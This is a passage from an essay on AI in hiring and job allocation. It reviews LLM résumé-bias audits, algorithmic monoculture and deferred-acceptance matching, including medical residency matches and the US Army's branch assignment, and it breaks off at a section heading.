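Audits disagree partly because they test different decisions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models whether to hire an applicant and, separately, what to pay. Women were about 14% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job, but most of the models offered them less money. Whether an audit of these models found a bias against men or against women would therefore depend on whether it tested only hiring or only pay.

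These models date from roughly the same period as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model that favoured men in the audit by Gao and colleagues, so the year of release can't fully explain the direction of the bias. Gerszberg and colleagues also told the models to evaluate everyone fairly, but this did not reliably reduce the gaps. Asking the models for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

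Audits also differ in which parts of a résumé they change. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. They changed names, titles, pronouns and affiliations, along with descriptions such as "people manager" for women and "technical lead" for men. Five models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

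Some of that gap reflects the descriptions, which a recruiter might treat as information about what job the person can do. Keita and colleagues therefore gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Where the effect was clear, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

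Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the employer and the job, and gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. An audit with a bare prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves inside an employer's hiring system. The old racial gap does seem to have reversed for yes-or-no decisions on simple profiles, but there is no good reason to expect that reversal everywhere.

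### Age and disability

Changing applicants' names is a good test for bias by race and gender but a poor one for bias by age and disability, which names mostly don't reveal. Yet applicants may face the most prejudice over age and disability. Keita and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of experiments with fictitious applicants, in which human employers discriminated against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

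Bone and colleagues signalled age through graduation dates. Each model chose between two applicants for a job that usually needs a degree, and one applicant appeared in younger versions, aged 22 to 35, and older versions, aged 45 to 58. After post-training, all ten models chose the older versions less often than the younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Post-training widened the gap in eight of the models. IBM's Granite 4, for example, showed no age gap before post-training and a 10-point gap afterwards.

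Olmo's developers published versions of the model from several stages of training. Its age bias came mainly from the stage in which it learned from example answers. That stage also did the most to improve its judgement of qualifications, so dropping it would make the model worse at judging them.

Some of the penalty may reflect experience rather than age itself. An older applicant with the same qualifications as a younger one has had more years to gain them, and a model might count that as a weakness. But employers using the model would still put older applicants at a disadvantage, and older applicants are among those suing the software company Workday over its screening tools.

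Evidence on disability is thinner. Keita and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested several signals, including disability and age, on 100 invented candidates for five jobs. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits, but measures of ranking stability and quality gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral résumés. The test was small and meant mainly to demonstrate the method.

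Résumé experiments also can't show what happens when a disability affects the measurement. A game that records reaction times may give a low score to someone with a hand tremor who would be an excellent accountant. To detect this, researchers would have to compare disabled workers' scores with their performance at work. Disabilities vary so much that one employer would rarely have enough workers with the same disability to make this comparison.

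### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that sells assessment games. Its software screened 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Applicants who failed were unlikely to get any attention from a person.

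| | Pass rate over all positions | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% |

Across all positions, Black applicants passed at 0.90 times the White rate, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But in about a tenth of positions, the model fell short of the rule by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Pooling the positions hides this because a high pass rate in one job can offset a low one in another. If software passed only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs, the overall rates could be equal. Laws that require bias audits need to account for this.

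The games contained no names, and pymetrics had tried to remove group differences from every model, so the results suggest that hiding group membership is not enough to prevent adverse impact. However, about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The study also did not test whether the games predicted job performance, so nobody can say how much of the gap consisted of mistakes.

### When many employers share a model

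Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 30%. With five independent models, each used by two employers, it is about 0.24%, and with two models it is 9%.

Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measure its effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. If two employers share a model that misjudges 30% of applicants, it fails the same 30% at both, compared with 9% if the failures were independent, so the ratio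 is 0.30 / 0.09, or about 3.3.

In their experiments on three standard datasets, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task. Two vendors that use the same language model may therefore still make different mistakes.

But employers that buy models from different companies may still get models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but an applicant whom one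 model misjudges may be more likely to be misjudged in the same way by another.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people randomly. But repeated rejection is evidence of a problem only when the applicant was suitable. If every firm had ranked the applicants perfectly, the same quarter would have got all the interviews and the other 75% would have got none.

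The same caution applies to the change Bone and colleagues found after post-training. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would usually choose the rival.

| Share of applicants excluded | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded race, gender and age group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded race, gender and age group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

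Most of the overall increase probably came from the models judging qualifications better and so agreeing more. The differences between groups are more troubling, because every group had the same qualifications. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants on average and 14.5% of younger ones. Unlike the human bias that Kline and colleagues measured, a bias shared by nearly all models leaves older applicants with few fairer employers to try.

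In the pymetrics records, 10% of people who applied to four positions failed at all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten failed at all ten. As a rough comparison, if four independent models had each failed 42% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% of people would have failed at all four. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used each position's actual pass rate and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in later applications.

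In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, by contrast, rejections by different employers were close to independent. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues take this to suggest that the excess is distinctive of centralized screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to agree on who was worse. Real applicants differ in ability, and even careful, independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones.

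When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant passed at least 52. This is somewhat reassuring, but people apply to only a few jobs. Even if they applied only to positions like those they had already tried, applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

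When an employer wrongly rejects one applicant, the post can go to another. Peng and Garg (2023) argue in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that if employers fill the same number of posts with or without a shared algorithm, the algorithm changes who is left without work but not how many people are.

In their model, all firms want the same applicants but estimate each applicant's true value with some random error. If every firm makes its own estimate, an applicant gets a job when the highest estimate exceeds a cutoff that all firms share. With many firms and no extreme errors, the best applicants almost always get at least one high estimate, so firms hire almost exactly the right people. If all firms use the same estimate, a single error that makes it too low can leave a strong applicant with no offer, and a weaker applicant gets the job.

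Applicants can also gain from a shared algorithm. Whoever impresses one firm impresses them all, so everyone who gets a job can choose their favourite firm. When firms make separate estimates, many people have to settle for whichever firm happened to like them. A shared algorithm also gives less of an advantage to people who can afford to send out many applications. For a fairly strong applicant, it means a better chance of the ideal job but a higher risk of having none.

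Peng and Garg suspect that a shared algorithm would do more harm if firms wanted different things, because it would give less weight to strengths that suit a particular firm. Employers in different occupations usually do want different things, and an allocator needs to find the strengths that suit each one.

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers, even if it is better than their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for two firms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In an invented example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A firm's own interviewer ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for interviewers and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The firms hire in random order.

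Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, their two hires are worth 4.47 on average, compared with 4.48 when both use interviewers. The firm that hires second gets the second candidate on a list that may already have misranked the first, whereas its own interviewer would assess everyone left afresh. The loss in this example is tiny. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses later work suggesting that such losses are usually modest when firms can choose their methods.

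Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm can pool many assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared a ranking based on the average of all their estimates picked slightly better people than firms that each used their own estimate. Both did better than firms that shared a ranking based on one estimate. So the danger is relying on one source of information. But someone would have to pay for the separate assessments, and a firm that buys one cheap screening tool has little reason to.

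### Arbitrary exclusion

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, made the best-known moral case against monoculture in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They accept that a single employer usually does no serious wrong by rejecting someone for a silly reason, such as the font of their résumé, because the applicant can go elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, a silly reason can shut someone out of much of the labour market. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone this widely needs a justification that an arbitrary rule can't provide.

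Their complaint does not depend on race, gender or any other group. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they consider exclusion on this scale unfair to the people excluded, even if overall accuracy is high. The paper describes a shared algorithm as a severe *bottleneck*, a narrow point that people have to pass through to reach many different opportunities.

Hedden and Raghavan are unconvinced. They repeat the point about a fixed number of jobs, and add that someone rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by all, since the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next. They also doubt that monoculture would exclude the same people year after year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination than dozens of different ones.

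These replies are strongest against the claim that monoculture leaves more people unemployed. They are less persuasive to someone whom a faulty score keeps out for a year, as reused game results could, because it is little comfort to her that somebody else got the job. Hedden and Raghavan also study a market in which algorithms rank everyone and firms work down the list until their posts are full. Under a fixed cutoff like the one pymetrics used, everyone below it fails, even if posts are still open.

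### Drawing lots near the cutoff

Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness, so that different employers give different people a chance. Usually this would mean a lottery among applicants with similar scores. An employer with 100 interviews to offer could give 50 to the applicants with the highest scores and draw lots among the next 100 for the other 50.

If ten employers share a model, someone just below the usual cutoff gets no interviews from any of them. If each employer runs its own lottery, the same person has an even chance each time, and the risk of getting no interview falls to about 1 in 1,000. Someone just above the cutoff, who would have had ten interviews, can expect about five. The total number of interviews stays the same, but a first interview usually improves someone's prospects more than a tenth does.

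Choosing at random between applicants with close scores sacrifices little performance, because such small differences barely predict who will do better. If scores correlate with performance at 0.3 and two applicants are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the higher scorer will do better about 51% of the time. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) tested a lottery for help such as training, using Swiss data on unemployed people. Randomizing half the places lowered the estimated benefit by only 0.8%.

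Hedden and Raghavan object that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They also question whether fairness calls for a lottery. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. But job applicants differ in merit, so perhaps the job should go to the strongest. This is a good objection to drawing lots among all applicants, but it has less force near the cutoff, where the employer can't tell whose claim is stronger.

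Lotteries would also let employers see how some people below the cutoff perform, much as the exploring algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* would. Hedden and Raghavan consider the lack of such exploration perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. In their simulations of repeated choices between two options, a society in which everyone shared the same information was more likely to settle on the worse option than one split into separate groups.

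A lottery can't repair a large bias, though. If a model takes so many points off older applicants that few of them come near the cutoff, few will enter the draw. A lottery also does less to spread opportunity when one allocator assigns every job. With ten employers, someone who loses one draw has nine more. A single allocator might draw only once, as Britain does when it gives new doctors a random rank for their training places, and the loser would have to wait for the next round, which could be years away.

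## Centralized matching and strategy-proofness

Premise 5 is that nobody can gain by gaming the assignment. Some professions have assigned people to jobs from ranked lists for decades, so there is good evidence on which kinds of gaming a procedure can prevent.

### Offers two years early

In the first half of the twentieth century, American hospitals competed for new doctors by making offers earlier and earlier. By 1944, they were hiring interns two years before the job began. Medical schools then agreed on a later common date, which created a new problem that Roth (1991) describes in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*. A student who had an offer from her third-choice hospital and was on the waiting list at her second choice would delay her answer as long as she could. Hospitals responded by shortening their deadlines, and by 1949 even 12 hours seemed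 too long. Some students accepted jobs they soon regretted, and others broke their word when a better offer came.

Something similar happened in Britain, where consultants (senior hospital doctors) promised some posts years in advance. Economists call this drift towards ever earlier offers *unravelling*.

In 1952, the American market for new doctors adopted a clearinghouse. Students and hospitals still interviewed each other, but then both sent in ranked lists, and a central procedure assigned students to hospitals. Taking part was voluntary, yet for about two decades around 95% of American medical graduates entered the match and took the job it gave them. Niederle and Roth list similar clearinghouses for medical subspecialists, for doctors in Canada and Britain, and for some new lawyers in Canada.

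### Deferred acceptance

The procedure behind the most successful clearinghouses is deferred acceptance. In the version where workers propose, it has four steps:

1. Each worker applies to the first employer on their list.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of posts it has, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected worker applies to the next employer on their list. Employers compare the new applicants with those they are holding, and may now reject someone they had kept.
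4. When no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply, the provisional matches become final.

Suppose that two workers, *a* and *b*, want jobs with two employers, *X* and *Y*, which have one post each.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worker *a* | *X* | *Y* |
| Worker *b* | *Y* | *X* |
| Employer *X* | *b* | *a* |
| Employer *Y* | *a* | *b* |

Worker *a* applies to *X*, and *b* applies to *Y*. Each employer has one applicant and keeps that person, so the procedure ends at once with *a* at *X* and *b* at *Y*.

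This matching is stable even though both employers got their second choice. *X* would rather have *b*, but *b* is happy at *Y*. (A stable matching also can't give anyone a partner they find unacceptable.)

Deferred acceptance always gives a stable result in simple markets like this. If a worker prefers another employer to the one she got, she must have applied there and been turned down for people the employer liked better. Since then, the employer has only replaced those people with ones it liked even more, so it still doesn't want her.

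If employers make the offers instead, *X* offers its job to *b* and *Y* offers its job to *a*, and both workers accept because they have no other offer. This matching is also stable, but now the employers get their first choices and the workers get their second. In larger markets too, each worker does at least as well when workers propose as in any other stable matching.

### Who can gain by lying

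When workers propose, deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for them, so no false list can get a worker a better job, whatever everyone else submits.

One way to see why is to set *a* aside and let the employers make offers to everyone else. Both offer their job to *b*, who takes *Y*, and *X* stays empty. *X* would then want *a* because its post is empty, and *Y* would want her because it prefers her to *b*. Worker-proposing deferred acceptance always gives a worker her favourite among the employers available to her in this way, so *a* gets *X*. Her own list doesn't affect which employers are available to her, only which of them she gets, so lying can't get her a better one and may get her one she likes less.

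Employers, however, can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose *X* falsely reports that it would accept only *b*. When *a* applies, *X* rejects her, and she applies to *Y*. *Y* prefers her to *b*, so it drops *b*, who then applies to *X*. The procedure ends with *a* at *Y* and *b* at *X*, so *X* gets its first choice, *b*, by lying.

Letting employers propose only changes which side can gain by misreporting its preferences. Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure can always produce a stable matching and also be strategy-proof for both sides. The example is enough to show this. If everyone is honest, only the two matchings described above are stable, because under any other, some worker and employer would rather be matched with each other. A stable procedure therefore has to choose one of those two.

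- If it chooses the one the workers prefer, *X* can report that it would accept only *b*. The only matching that is stable on the new lists puts *b* at *X* and *a* at *Y*, so any stable procedure must choose it, and *X* gains.
- If it chooses the one the employers prefer, *a* can report that she would accept only *X*. The only matching that is stable on those lists puts *a* at *X* and *b* at *Y*, so *a* gains.

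Tossing a coin between the two matchings doesn't help, because either lie would still guarantee the liar the matching they prefer, instead of an even chance of it. Employers with several posts are even harder to keep honest. Roth later showed that no stable procedure makes honesty always best for them, even if they propose.

It makes sense for an allocator to protect the workers, who have more at stake in any one match. Deferred acceptance would also remove Ana's reason to deliberately do badly on anything that looks like surveying. If she lists nursing first, the surveying employer's opinion of her matters only after the hospital has rejected her for good. A high surveying score therefore can't keep her from getting the nursing job, whereas it could under an allocator that maximizes total predicted performance.

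### Seven British schemes

From the 1960s, regions of Britain's National Health Service set up their own clearinghouses for new doctors, using different procedures. Roth found precise descriptions of seven, which let him test whether stability made a clearinghouse last.

| Scheme | How it matched people | Stable? | By 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle, Birmingham | multiplied the two sides' rankings of each other and made the matches with the lowest product first | No | abandoned |
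| Edinburgh (1967) | filled consultants' first choices first, then their second choices, and so on | No | abandoned |
| Edinburgh (1969), Cardiff | deferred acceptance, adapted to local rules | Yes, with rare exceptions | in use |
| London Hospital, Cambridge | gave points for high rankings and chose the matching with the most points | No | in use |

In Newcastle and Birmingham, if a student and consultant ranked each other first, the product of their rankings was 1, so the computer always matched them. If they ranked each other third, the product was 9. In one of Roth's examples, such a pair is not matched because the consultant's sixth choice ranks him first, which gives a product of only 6. Both members of the pair end up with their sixth choice.

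They could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first, and people learned to do so. As more of them made private deals, anyone who submitted an honest list had to compete for the remaining posts and students, and had a stronger reason to make a deal the next year. Shortly before Newcastle gave up its scheme in 1981, students and consultants in up to 80% of cases were using the computer only to register a first preference.

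Doctors and consultants made deals before the match even in some regions where it was compulsory. Doctors there could take up a local post only through the clearinghouse, and nobody could refuse a match and arrange another in the region. An allocator with the legal power to enforce its assignments could run into the same problem.

The London and Cambridge schemes are the awkward cases for Roth's theory. They worked much like an allocator that maximizes total predicted performance, except that they added up people's rankings. London's point system could even separate a student and a consultant who had ranked each other first if this raised the total. Yet both schemes survived. Each served a single medical school, where people knew each other, and a Cambridge organizer told Roth that refusing a post "would be considered pretty bad form". The doctors may also have been making deals, since about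 70% of the Cambridge matches were between mutual first choices.

Seven schemes are too few to show by counting whether stability helps a scheme survive. If it made no difference, there would still be a 29% chance that both stable schemes were among the four survivors. The way the failed schemes broke down is better evidence, because the private deals in Newcastle and Birmingham were just what those procedures rewarded.

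### How many people could gain

Roth proved that someone can gain by lying in some markets, but his result doesn't show how often this happens. By the mid-1990s, many American medical students suspected that their match favoured hospitals and that clever applicants could game it. The organizers asked Roth to design a new procedure, which Roth and Peranson (1999) describe in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*.

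The old procedure mostly had hospital programs propose, while the new one has applicants propose. Roth and Peranson ran both on the lists from five past matches, each with more than 20,000 applicants and 3,000 programs. They looked for participants who could have done better by cutting off the bottom of their list, as *X* did when it refused to accept *a*.

| Most who could have gained in a year | Old procedure | New procedure |
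|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 11 to 22 | 0 to 9 |
| Programs | 12 to 23 | 18 to 36 |

(The ranges cover the five years.)

Even those few would have needed to know a great deal about other people's lists, because an applicant who cut her list one line too short would have ended up with no job. The new procedure's figure for applicants is not always zero because the real market has complications, such as couples who want two jobs in the same city. With couples, a stable matching may not exist, although the organizers had found one every year. They adopted the new procedure in 1997 and first used it in 1998.

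The submitted lists might already have been dishonest, which would have hidden some chances to gain. Roth and Peranson checked this by simulating markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. The chances were just as rare when there were 10,000 or more applicants and each interviewed for only 15 jobs. In those markets, fewer than 0.1% of applicants got a different job depending on which side proposed, even when tastes were completely unrelated. But when 1,000 applicants could each interview for all 1,000 jobs, that share rose to more than 90%.

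Short lists therefore did much to make the medical match hard to game. If AI agents ranked thousands of vacancies for each person, as Shahidi and colleagues suggest, which side proposed would matter much more, and employers would have more chances to gain by lying. These effects would be smaller if most people agreed on which jobs were best.

### People who lie when honesty is best

People can benefit from a strategy-proof procedure only if they realize that they should be honest, and many don't. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a matching task with money at stake, just after the students had taken part in the real match. Submitting an honest ranking was the best strategy, but 23% submitted a false one.

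Misreporting is hard to detect outside experiments because nobody can see what people truly want. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found a way to detect it in data from Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology. Applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding, and some ranked the unfunded place higher, although the funding came with no conditions. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) describes such cases as "obvious misrepresentations".

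Confusion is one explanation. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) reports an experiment in which many people learned to work out the procedure's results but still did not understand that honesty was best. Participants understood this better when the instructions described a menu of options that their own list could not change, much like the argument about *a* above.

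Other people may misreport their preferences deliberately. Someone who ranks a dream job first and doesn't get it may feel worse than someone who never asked for it. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* argues that applicants leave out such options to avoid disappointment. In its experiment, the same people ranked their options honestly when assigned some scores and falsely when assigned others, which is hard to explain if they only misunderstood the rules. In an experiment with real goods, *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023) found that people valued a good less when they had ranked it lower.

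Applicants may also leave out options that seem hopeless. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) cites evidence from Chile that college applicants omitted programmes they had little chance of entering, even when they had room to list more. This does no harm if they are right about their chances, but someone who underestimates hers can miss out on a place she would have won.

Some applicants misreport their preferences because the rules make it sensible. Many school systems limit how many choices an applicant can list. As *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains, deferred acceptance is then no longer strategy-proof, because an applicant who lists only popular schools may get none of them. To get honest lists, a job allocator would therefore have to let people rank as many jobs as they liked.

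These mistakes weaken one of the main arguments for strategy-proof procedures, that they put naive applicants on an equal footing with sophisticated ones. Anxious or badly advised people still lose out if they leave out jobs they could have had. The organizers cannot detect this, because a list without nursing looks the same whether the applicant dislikes nursing or has given up on it.

Simpler procedures seem to help. The economist Shengwu Li found in 2017 that most such mistakes disappeared when people took turns choosing from what was left. Each person can see the available options and take the best one without having to predict anything. But this works only when every employer would rank the applicants the same way.

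### How the US Army assigns occupations

The US Army once used that method. Until the late 1970s, cadets at the military academy at West Point gathered in an auditorium, and officials called their names in order of merit, a ranking based on academic, physical and military performance. Each cadet chose a *branch*, such as infantry or engineering, from those with places left. In the 1980s, the Army replaced the gathering with lists in which cadets ranked the branches, but it kept the same rule.

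The US Army's assignment of new officers to branches is the closest existing case of central assignment to occupations. West Point and the Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC), a larger programme at civilian universities, assign branches to 70% of new Army officers. Refusing is expensive for cadets. A 2018 West Point graduate who left early without a medical or similar reason owed the government up to $236,052 for their education, according to Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2024) in *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process*.

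The old rule was strategy-proof, but the Army complicated it in 2006 because too many young officers were leaving. Cadets could now offer to serve three extra years in a branch in return for higher priority for a quarter of its places. They ranked the branches as before and separately ticked those for which they would serve longer.

Those answers left out information the Army needed. A cadet who ranked aviation first and engineering second, and ticked aviation, could not say on the form whether she preferred aviation with three extra years to engineering without them. Some cadets also had to serve extra years for a place they would have got anyway. *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2021), an earlier version of the same research, reports that this happened to about 22 West Point cadets a year in the classes of 2014 to 2019.

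Sönmez and a colleague proposed a fix in 2013, but the Army kept the old system. Officials thought the known errors were rare and that they could correct them by hand. They could not detect other errors because the form did not ask for the preferences needed to find them.

The problem grew when the Army tried to match cadets to branches by talent. Branches had begun interviewing cadets and rating them high, medium or low, and for the class of 2020 those ratings helped decide who got in. The Army switched to a form of deferred acceptance, modelled partly on the medical match. Cadets who offered extra service gained priority for every place in a branch, but only above others with the same rating. The Army assigned the branches first, then decided which volunteers had to serve the extra years, starting with those who had the lowest priority.

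Suppose a branch took 100 cadets, and 50 of them had volunteered. The Army would require extra service from the 25 lowest-ranked volunteers and none from the other 25. A cadet with fairly high priority could therefore volunteer to get ahead of others, hoping that someone else would have to serve the extra time. A cadet who was sure of a place did better not to volunteer. Anyone in between had to guess what the others would do. Needless extra service became nearly four times as common as under the 2006 system, and surveys suggested that cadets were losing trust in the process.

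The Army used deferred acceptance, but the procedure as a whole was not strategy-proof because the Army had added a second decision, about years of service, that cadets could manipulate.

For the class of 2021, Greenberg and his colleagues redesigned the system so that cadets rank combinations of branch and length of service. The cadet in the example can now rank aviation first, engineering second and aviation with three extra years third. The procedure works much like deferred acceptance. Cadets apply for these combinations in order of preference, and each branch fills its ordinary places by normal priority and the rest by a priority order that favors cadets who offer extra service.

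Greenberg and colleagues proved that this is the only procedure that meets five conditions the Army cared about:

- No cadet gets a result worse than going unassigned.
- No place stays empty if an unassigned cadet would take it on normal terms.
- No cadet loses a place they wanted to someone with lower priority who got it on the same terms.
- Extra service raises priority exactly as far as the Army's policy allows.
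- No cadet can gain by submitting a false ranking.

West Point and ROTC both adopted it. The Army had worried that ranking combinations would be too complicated. But many cadets valued the option, though not all used it.

The proof takes the branches' priorities as given, so it doesn't conflict with Roth's result. A branch might still gain by rating cadets dishonestly. The system also depends on cadets saying what they want and on officers rating people they have interviewed, so its success is no evidence that inferred wishes or traits could replace those statements or ratings.

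### Deals before the match

The redesign removed the cadets' reason to lie, but this doesn't show that they ended up in jobs they do better. The Army tested whether deferred acceptance has that effect in a different group, officers already serving and due for a new post. Davis, Greenberg and Jones (2023), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance*, divided these officers and posts into 115 separate markets by rank and occupation. In randomly chosen markets, officer-proposing deferred acceptance produced the matches, which career managers could then adjust. In the others, managers made the matches themselves after reading both sides' rankings.

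Deferred acceptance left fewer cases in which an officer lost a job to someone who had ranked it lower and whom the unit had also ranked lower. It also saved managers work. Officers matched this way were 1.1 percentage points less likely to leave the Army in the first year, but after two years the difference was only 0.3 points and could easily have been due to chance. Deferred acceptance had no detectable effect on performance ratings or, on average, on promotions. The results were better in markets with inexperienced managers, where it raised the chance of promotion by 2.9 points.

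The average effect was small partly because both methods produced many of the same matches. In about 45% of matches, the officer and the unit had ranked each other first. This could happen without any prior agreement if they wanted the same things, so Davis and colleagues looked at units that had advertised several identical jobs. An officer and a unit that had not been in contact would often have ranked different copies of the same job first. Officers and units picked the same copy far more often than they would have by chance, which is strong evidence that they had agreed on it beforehand.

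When officers learned their new posts, only 69% said they had been honest about their first choice, and the share was not significantly higher under deferred acceptance. Some of the others may have had good reason to lie. The guarantee that workers can't gain by lying assumes that employers' rankings don't depend on what workers tell them. When a unit will rank an officer highly only if he promises to rank it first, he may do better to make and keep that promise, even if he would prefer another unit.

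The Army adopted deferred acceptance for all of these markets anyway, since it saved work and did no apparent harm. It had helped more in markets where officers and units would have found it harder to coordinate. In those markets, more officers submitted honest rankings, and more were still in the Army two years later.

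## When the machine infers preferences instead of asking

Deferred acceptance protects workers who submit their own lists, because they cannot get a better job by submitting a false one. If an AI writes the list, as Shahidi and colleagues propose, the guarantee applies to the preferences the AI recorded, even if they are wrong. In the market with workers *a* and *b* and employers *X* and *Y*, suppose the AI wrongly records that *a* prefers *Y*. Deferred acceptance then sends her to *Y*, which ranks her above *b*, so she loses the job at *X* even though the mechanism works as designed.

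The mistake also deprives *b* of the job at *Y*, even though *b*'s own list was correct. The result would pass a stability check, even one that used everyone's true wishes, because it is the stable matching that the employers prefer.

How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what the AI produces. If it writes a ranking, the true ranking is still the best one for *a* to have on file, so she has reason to help the AI get it right. She may have to exaggerate to do so. For example, if the AI gives pay too much weight, she might say that she doesn't care about money. If the allocator instead assigns people by a fit score, there is no ranking for the guarantee to apply to. *a* may then benefit from looking worse than she is at a job she doesn't want, as Ana did.

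### Turning a description into a ranking

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested whether a language model could write such rankings. They asked 781 people who do paid online tasks to describe what they liked and disliked, and then rank 50 tasks themselves. One person wanted short tasks that work on a phone. Another avoided anything about animals after a task had shown upsetting material without warning.

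The model scored each task from 0, for the person's least preferred task, to 1, for their favourite. A score of 0.7 meant the model estimated that the person would be equally happy with that task for certain or with a lottery that gave a 70% chance of their favourite and a 30% chance of their least preferred. The resulting rankings were much closer to people's own than random rankings would have been, and closest for people who had put the most work into theirs. But the economists took each person's favourite from that person's own list, so the model did not have to infer it.

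They then simulated markets of 50 people and invited everyone back to choose among the tasks that three procedures would have given them. The first let people pick in random order, following their own rankings. The second used the AI's scores and gave everyone an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each task. In the third, each person applied for a single task.

When few people wanted the same tasks, participants chose the single application most often, about 45% of the time. When many people did, the AI-based match became more popular, but participants chose the match based on their own rankings most often. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that participants preferred the AI's matches under heavy competition. The procedures also differed in ways other than where the preferences came from, so we can't tell from these choices how well the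 AI inferred participants' preferences.

The experiment gives clearer evidence that people are bad at ranking long lists. The 50 tasks started in random order, and sorting them fully would have taken about 39 moves on average. The lists people submitted were only about 19 moves from the starting order, because people had arranged their favourites and left most of the rest alone. Teams of MBA students did much the same, to a lesser degree, when ranking 31 company projects, even though the ranking determined what they would work on all semester. An AI-written list therefore only has to improve on a half-sorted one.

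The Strange Loop Canon blog post *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a newer experiment in which the same economists used up to 100 options. People's effort levelled off as the lists grew, while the AI could apply a written description to one more option with almost no extra work. The post also reports a simulation in which shoppers looked for contractors. AI improved the matches mainly by drawing more information from what shoppers had written, and follow-up questions added little. The simulated shoppers had fixed preferences from the start, so an agent might still help real people discover what they want.

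AI agents may also avoid some of the mistakes people make when they submit lists. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models reported preferences truthfully much more often than people do under deferred acceptance. That could help an applicant who would otherwise leave nursing off her list because she had given up on it. But a truthful agent that has misread *a* will still submit the wrong list. The agents' behavior also did not follow the theory closely, since they were not always more truthful under one strategy-proof procedure than under a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof.

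### Meeting people or searching copies

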